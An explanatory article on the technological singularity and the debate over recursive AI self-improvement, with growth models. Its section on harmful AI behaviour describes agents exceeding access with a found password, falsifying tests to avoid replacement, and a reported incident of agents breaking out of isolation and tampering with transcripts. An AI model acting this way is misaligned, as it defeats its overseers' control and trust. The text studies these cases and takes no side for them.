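# The technological singularity and the governance of harmful AI behaviour

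## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast, or in directions too strange, for people to predict or control. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the early 2000s, mostly outside academic journals. In its best-known version, the cause is a loop in which people use artificial intelligence (AI) to build better AI, which speeds up the next round of building. Part of that loop now exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

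### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument for such a loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mainly interested in the brain, and guessed that the first machine to outthink people would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. That guess still looks reasonable, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. But the paper is famous for a passage of a few lines, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes as the basic argument for a singularity.

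Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Suppose engineers build a machine, A, that is better than they are at designing machines. A can then design a machine, B, that is better than anything the engineers could have designed. Since the engineers designed A, B must be better than A. By the same reasoning, B can design a still better machine, C, and C can design D, so people have to supply only the first machine.

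The argument does not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If B improves on A by 10 per cent, C on B by 1 per cent, D on C by 0.1 per cent, and so on, the improvements never end, but the total gain over A stays below 12 per cent. Most of the later dispute concerns these two questions of size and time, including Chalmers's restatement of the argument as numbered premises and the growth equations that economists have applied to it.

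Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows common usage in calling the repeated process recursive self-improvement. The term includes cases where people still do almost all of the research and cases where improvement soon fizzles out. In full recursive self-improvement, no human researchers remain in the loop. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI itself, in which years of advances happen in months or less.

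### Vinge and Kurzweil

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. They had discussed how technical progress kept accelerating and seemed to approach "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word its present use in a 1983 magazine column and then at a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA.

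Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and expected only a glut of technical riches without it. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can test a plan in their heads before acting on it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded".

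AI was only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Based on the steady growth of computing power, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

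Good and Vinge had different views on whether people could control an ultraintelligent machine. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge did not expect it to be docile, and wrote that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins. He also did not expect laws to hold the technology back, because each advance brought such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only let somebody else gain it.

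The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead argued for a singularity by extrapolating from history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he claims that an evolutionary process, in which he includes technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Its rate of progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal period of time. He adds that success attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself. In his account, any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but another method then takes over and growth continues.

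Kurzweil's best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He added a long list of milestones, from the first cells through fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web, and concluded that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its opening years. The computing figures are measurements, but nobody has a comparable unit for progress in general, so the ten-year doubling and the 20,000-year figure are closer to impressions.

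### Three claims with one name

The word "singularity" by now covered several claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the future of AI, distinguished three of them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's claim that once technology improves intelligence, the improved intelligence produces further improvements. The *event horizon*, a term from the physics of black holes, is Vinge's claim that the arrival of minds smarter than ours makes the future radically strange or, in the strong form, wholly unpredictable. *Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming.

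Each can be true without the others. Suppose human engineers, with better instruments and larger budgets, doubled the pace of invention every decade for a century, but no machine ever learned to design another. Change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion, and anyone could forecast reasonably well by extrapolating the trend.

An intelligence explosion could also happen without a long period of accelerating progress before it, and without a point beyond which people can't predict what will happen. For example, technology might advance at an even pace for two hundred years until one laboratory builds a system that can design its own successor. Thirty generations might then follow within a year, each doing exactly what its published specification promised, and the last might produce the list of medicines that its builders had predicted.

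A horizon, a point beyond which the future is unpredictable, could exist without accelerating progress or repeated improvements in intelligence. Suppose that a research institute builds a single mind far cleverer than any person, that neither the institute nor the mind can find a way to improve on it, and that progress everywhere else is slowing down. Nobody could predict what this mind would propose next, or what the world would look like once people had acted on its proposals.

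Yudkowsky points out that the claims contradict one another in their strong forms. Using Kurzweil's curve to forecast the computing power of the year 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human machines will arrive before then without changing the curve. Good's argument implies that these machines would make progress faster than the curve predicts, while Vinge's implies that nobody could forecast progress after they arrive.

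The strong form of the horizon claim is the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, arguing that to predict its moves you must play chess at its level. That is true, but even a beginner playing against Deep Blue could predict that it would win. Kurzweil also held that people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

People still conflate these claims in public. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the singularity had arrived, and in the same remarks described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Taken literally, this is a claim about accelerating change, and it could be true even if Good and Vinge were both wrong.

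### Does anything reach infinity?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity no longer has a finite value. Exponential growth never reaches such a point. A computer that doubles in speed every two years is about a million times faster after forty years, and its speed is still finite after four thousand years.

Chalmers repeats an example that Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which computers do the designing. Machines as intelligent as people need two years to double their own speed. Once they think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so an infinite number of doublings would fit in before the fourth year ended, and a graph of their speed would climb towards a vertical line at that date. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent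 of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent.

Real machines would not reach the vertical line. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics do not allow the doublings to go on forever. Chan and colleagues add that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Ord is unsure whether anyone who works on these models believes in a literal infinity. Modellers typically claim only that such a curve could fit a substantial stretch of the real path better than an exponential does, until some limit slows growth.

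Nothing grows for ever, as critics of the singularity often object, but the effects of growth in machine capability depend on where its limits lie. If capability levelled off at a million times its present level, the mathematical singularity would never have occurred, but people would still have lived through a change too fast for them to predict or control. Most writers on AI now use "singularity" in this looser sense.

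### The vocabulary of present-day AI

Good wrote about machines in general, but the machines now in question are AI models. Developers make them by *training*, which means running vast amounts of data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish initial training from "post-training", which includes refining the model for specific tasks, and find that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that train them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers.

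An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from earlier systems because they can directly change the software and surroundings in which they work. If a chatbot wrongly advises someone to delete a folder, the folder remains until that person follows the advice, but an agent with the right permissions can delete it directly.

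*Alignment* is the extent to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is its failure to do so. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), frontier developers have not yet found a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals and take the intended actions.

*Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. By Chalmers's rough measure, a superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in specific domains such as mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general. Such a system would not yet be a superintelligence because its abilities would be too narrow.

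### Misuse, opportunistic behaviour and malicious behaviour

AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence can do serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Dividing malfunctions further by what a system gains from breaking a rule helps with questions of blame and prevention.

*Misuse* is harm that a person does using an AI system. For example, a man who wants to extort money from a dental clinic might tell an agent to find a way into the clinic's patient records, and the agent does as he asks.

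*Opportunistic behaviour* is rule-breaking that helps an AI system complete its assigned task. For example, suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile the month's accounts by Friday. The agent is not allowed to open the payroll folder, but it comes across a manager's password in an old email. It uses the password to open the folder, which nobody asked it to do, and delivers the accounts on time.

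*Malicious behaviour* is deception or harm in pursuit of a goal that nobody assigned. For example, a company has an agent test the newer system that is due to replace it. Nobody gave the agent the goal of staying in service, but it falsifies the results to make the newer system look unsafe, tells the engineers that the tests were sound, and avoids being replaced.

These cases need different remedies. A check on who may use the agent might have stopped the extortionist, but it would not have helped in the bookkeeper's case, because the bookkeeper was honest. Tighter password security would have kept the bookkeeper's agent out of the payroll folder, but it would not have prevented the falsified tests, because the agent that falsified them needed no access beyond its job.

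Real incidents can be harder to classify than invented ones because investigators have to infer the purpose of the actions they see. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All of that could have been an opportunistic way to do well on the tests. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their conduct, which is harder to explain as part of the task.

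## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

Good never specified how much each machine would improve on the one before it. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in 2010 with an explicit assumption about design ability, and later critics have focused on that assumption.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
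2. *Extension*: if so, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will soon follow.
3. *Amplification*: if so, superintelligence will soon follow.

Chalmers allows centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the others, so the argument could succeed even if Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates were far too early. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside the question of whether a machine could be conscious.

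In support of the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) think that progress in machine learning since then makes the premise more plausible.

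The extension premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software isn't either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the algorithm or training for longer. Today's frontier models come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010. A sceptic would have to hold that human intelligence is close to a ceiling, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level.

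The amplification premise is Good's chain of machines. Suppose the first system to surpass its creators is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. For the chain to continue, that system must be able to build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and each successor must be able to do the same. Chalmers adds the missing assumption, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the chain reaches it within 49 generations. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, which Chalmers calls diminishing returns, the chain may level off not far above the human level.

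Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also shows how to state the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. If machines that are better at programming can write machines that are better still, and the ability to do science rises with programming ability, then both abilities explode. Other abilities might not, and Chalmers leaves open whether a machine that became far better at programming would also become better at, say, making peace.

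### Defeaters

Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would only be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

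Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others concern motives: people might decide not to build such systems, governments might forbid them, or an AI system might see no advantage in creating its successor. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might block the technology, most thought it would not, because a foreign power would then develop it first. Bales and colleagues similarly expect refusals to be local and temporary as long as no global body can enforce a ban. The possibility that a disaster could halt AI progress gives them little comfort, because one severe enough to end it permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself.

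### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a different form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort ÷ resistance

Bostrom calls the design effort "optimization power" and weights it by quality, so an hour from a good engineer counts for more than an hour from a poor one. Resistance, which he calls "recalcitrance", is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If a team supplies 100 units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence requires 20, intelligence rises by 5 units a month.

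At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point when AI systems begin to supply most of it. After that, every gain in intelligence increases the effort available for the next. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's worked example of this second case, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite in month 18.

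Chalmers's thesis combines how good the designers are with how hard the problem has become. Bostrom's formula separates the two, so a critic can accept that AI systems will be excellent researchers and still doubt that they will progress quickly.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He denies that there is good reason to expect the growth that is supposed to follow. He is attacking the extreme hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving systems will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude (several factors of ten) beyond us. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most advocates assume faster growth.

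In a modest version of the argument, AI speeds up AI research enough to quickly change what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and progress may then level off. Not all of Thorstad's objections apply to this version.

He begins by arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Past rapid growth is weak evidence of future rapid growth, as forecasts of world population show. A well-known 1960 model fitted the historical figures to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The comparison is a fair objection to the claim that AI will improve explosively through many orders of magnitude. It is a weaker objection to the modest version, which predicts only a burst of growth, because the population did have such a burst, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

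Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort increased enormously, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Thorstad concedes that this may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so the objection is aimed at the extreme version.

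The objection that research gets harder over time is incomplete. Rising difficulty slows progress only if research effort doesn't rise faster, and in the case of Moore's law, effort kept up for four decades. Companies can't keep multiplying human researchers indefinitely, but AI researchers are software. As Ord explains, if they make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research.

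Bottlenecks are a more general threat to the argument. If nine-tenths of a process can run as fast as you like and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies this point, from work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to self-improvement, which may have to wait for mines, power plants and chip factories. The limit depends on how much of AI research is hard to speed up. A tenfold limit would rule out the extreme version of an intelligence explosion but still allow ten years of progress in one. If half of the work couldn't be sped up, the limit would be twofold, and even the modest version would be doubtful.

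Testing new ideas may be one of the slow parts of AI self-improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model does not improve merely by learning to reproduce its own output, and that it also needs a way to test each proposed change against some other standard. This counts against a model improving itself just by training on text it has written. It does not rule out a loop in which AI systems rewrite training code, run experiments and keep the changes that work, but those experiments take time and computing power.

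Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to the highest level physics allows, and such limits would rule out the modest version only if they were close to the level of current systems. Some improvements also need no new hardware, because better software can get more out of existing chips.

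### What counts as twice as intelligent?

Thorstad's last general objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

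The result depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for the logarithm of that measure. He restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of what "far more intelligent" means, but intuition is not enough to decide whether a chess program's improvement should be measured as 400 points or as a tenfold increase in its odds of winning.

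Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, had already responded to Chalmers by asking what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Bales and colleagues make the problem more precise. The claim that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence means that one equals the other multiplied by a constant, which makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied. Perhaps we can only rank minds. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and puts diamond at 10 and fluorite at 4, but it does not follow that diamond is two and a half times as hard as fluorite. If intelligence is like that, the proportionality thesis cannot be meaningfully stated, so it is neither true nor false.

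This counts against Chalmers's formulation of the argument, and equally against any claim that intelligence grows "linearly". It counts less strongly against the modest version, which does not need a scale of intelligence. An AI company can instead count how many months its researchers need to reach a given result with and without AI systems.

### Turing, Moore's law and the Library of Congress

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

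Thorstad calls this the observational argument and finds two faults with it. It relies on a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is no evidence about the fortieth round of self-improvement. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, and it is far from obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the thesis with almost no support from history, though they do not show that it is false.

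Bales and colleagues agree that the thesis needs more evidence, but find it less outlandish than it sounds. A 10 per cent gain in one system might give human engineers an idea for improving a different one, and that improvement might take years of trial and error. If each generation took years, however, the explosion could still fit Chalmers's account, which allows decades, but not that of Bostrom, who thought it highly likely that the transition to superintelligence would take anywhere from minutes to a few years.

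Bostrom gives more reasons than Chalmers does, and Thorstad examines them. Three are that engineers might simplify the first software copy of a brain so that it runs faster, give an AI system more to read (the entire Library of Congress, for instance), or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. Humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, or that AI systems might pass some threshold of general reasoning and then improve rapidly. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without adding evidence for it. That seems fair for a book published in 2014, but researchers can measure whether AI systems now contribute to their own improvement.

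Bostrom's most specific argument uses Moore's law. He supposes that computers doubled in capability every 18 months while people put a roughly constant effort into improving them. Each doubling took the same effort but added twice as much capability as the one before, so resistance to improvement must have halved each time. If that continued after AI systems took over the work, capability would grow to infinity.

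Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since it took about eighteen times as much research to double the capacity of a chip in 2014 as in 1971. This alone does not refute Bostrom, who defines resistance as the effort per added unit, because the effort per added transistor fell steeply. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold over the same period, so eighteen times the effort produced yearly additions about three million times as large. Bostrom's conclusion would still hold if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts.

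The main weakness is that intelligence probably did not grow as fast as transistor counts. If capability rose by roughly equal steps over those decades, then eighteen times the effort produced the same gain each year, and resistance to improvement rose eighteenfold. Whether Moore's law supports Bostrom or Thorstad depends on how one converts transistor counts into intelligence, and nobody knows how to do that.

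### The case for a weaker hypothesis

Thorstad (2022), a working paper, called the growth assumptions "implausible", but the published article of the same title softens this to "undersupported". The later word fits the evidence better, because showing that Chalmers and Bostrom argued badly for sustained growth doesn't show that it won't happen.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of AI models by enough to matter for safety. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) also separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Unlike the first paper, it also defends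 the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and its own mathematical model.

Thorstad would dispute the phrase "nearly as worrying". If AI improves more slowly, people have more time to react and a single project is less likely to dominate the rest. Anyone who predicts human extinction must then explain how less powerful systems could cause it. But a society that had to absorb several years of AI progress in a few months could still suffer many harms short of extinction.

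Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also co-wrote the more reserved review by Bales and colleagues, which concludes that neither the proponents nor their critics have made a fully convincing case. Bales and colleagues rightly ask why anyone should prefer the proportionality thesis to its rival, diminishing returns. Neither Chalmers's example of Turing nor Thorstad's examples from drug research can settle that question for AI systems that do AI research, because none of them involves a workforce that grows with each discovery.

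People disagree about how much such a workforce would add. When Kirk-Giannini presented the new paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two researchers, who bring different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring must eventually settle for weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. Both views imply that the first few copies would be valuable, so the disagreement is about how much is gained by adding many more.

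Suppose that the copies add effort in proportion to their number, and that each doubling of AI's research capacity takes one and a half times as much work as the last. A human team of constant size would need one and a half times as long for each doubling, so progress would slow. If AI systems did all of the work, each doubling would also double the workforce, so the next would take only three-quarters as long, and progress would accelerate. But if each doubling took three times as much work as the last, it would take one and a half times as long even with the growing AI workforce. Ideas get harder to find in all of these cases, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

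## When would self-improvement accelerate, and when would it fade?

Most recent models use an equation from the economist Charles Jones to compare the growth of an AI workforce with the rising difficulty of research. Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the research labour that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues write the speed at which A rises as

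dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Lambda (λ) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of improvements they make in a month. If λ is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the improvements, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another.

Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every month. If β were 1, the team would add the same absolute amount every month, so its percentage gain would halve each time A doubled. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the source of the eighteenfold figure for Moore's law, reports falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms, so β is very probably above 0. If so, progress would fade with a fixed human workforce.

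Full automation changes this because more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionately more AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it fades.

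If λ is 1 and the work grows by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling of A, β is about 0.6 and r is about 1.7. If the work triples instead, β is about 1.6 and r is about 0.6.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which this section calls p. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 but p is 1.5. Either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, since p is above 1 exactly when r is.

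The weakest step is the claim that E rises in proportion to A. It follows directly if better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run. If better software instead makes them more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain is equivalent to a proportionate increase in the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. Ord points out that the equation strictly describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He thinks it may still be a useful lower bound, because developers could choose to make their systems more intelligent whenever that worked better.

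The workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models.

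### One loop that speeds up and one that slows down

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

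Now suppose that λ − β is −0.3. Each doubling then takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of A | Months if λ − β = 0.39 | Months if λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| All nine | 17 | 107 |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good in both cases. The accelerating loop takes about 17 months to complete them and ends at more than ten times its original pace, so a year of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. The fading loop takes almost nine years and ends at about 15 per cent of its original pace. If the accelerating loop carried on, it would complete infinitely many more doublings in less than two further months, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

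Both columns start at today's pace, so they leave out the jump that might come at full automation, when a company's workforce could go from thousands of people to millions of AI researchers. If that jump made research ten times faster at the outset, even the fading loop would complete its nine doublings in about 11 months. An r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process but not a burst of very fast progress. Ord likewise warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers by fitting a decade of progress into each year.

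### How reliable are the estimates of r?

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates behind this example in 2025, using historical data. Their central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent credible intervals (ranges with a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value, given the model) are very wide. They run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one field, from 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and from 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. The central values suggest acceleration, but only the third interval lies entirely above 1, so the evidence does not rule out fading.

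The value of λ also looks odd. Ord notes that λ in Jones's equation is at most 1, because adding researchers leads to duplicated work. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress. If λ is really 1 and r stays at about 1.39, then β is about 0.72, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates because the ratio of λ to β is unchanged, but it accelerates more slowly because the difference between them is smaller.

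Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the estimates could be wrong. They may be too high because AI companies acquired much more computing power over the same period, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added chips. For example, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Its inventors would have looked less productive if computing power had not grown. A software-only explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, so r could be lower than it was in the past.

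On the other hand, most estimates cover only initial training, so they miss progress in post-training and in the tools that surround a model. They may also undervalue ability. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, a modest gain in ability could be worth far more than the equation allows.

Other errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong. Economists have tested this kind of equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, and it may not hold for the much faster growth of an intelligence explosion.

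### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real developers train a system, put it to work, and use the results to build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, and shows that it determines whether capability could reach infinity by some date.

Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinity by a given date would take infinitely many generations before that date. The generation times must therefore add up to a finite total. The gains must also add up to more than any finite number, or capability would level off. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

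Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If every generation takes at least a day, no more than 365 fit into a year, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. But if each generation takes half as long as the last, a singularity occurs even if the gains shrink from 1 to ½ to ⅓ to ¼ and so on, because their sum eventually passes every finite number.

Yudkowsky's speed explosion is a loop of this kind. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already described it in 1985. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to four years and the gains have no limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

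If each generation took at least three months, perhaps because engineers could not build and test a new chip any faster, the first four doublings would still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months and finish in month 45. From then on, speed would double every three months. In month 48, when Solomonoff's computers would have become infinitely fast, these computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start. There would be no singularity, but speed would continue to grow sixteenfold a year. Ten years after the start, the computers would be more than 500 million times as fast, unless they met some other limit first.

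Ord thinks there is likely a minimum time that each generation of improvement must take. An agent can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and the gains soon run out. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He suggests that an intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the generations, settle into much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and then level off.

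This makes early evidence hard to interpret. In the continuous equation, any p above 1 leads to a singularity, but with separate generations, progress can stay faster than exponential indefinitely and still be finite on every date. Suppose an index of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. That would look like the approach to a singularity, but the index would never reach infinity, even if the pattern continued indefinitely. A month of slower growth would not show that an explosion was impossible, either.

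### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the number of these AI researchers grew tenfold while the stock of chips stayed the same, each would have a tenth as much computing power for experiments.

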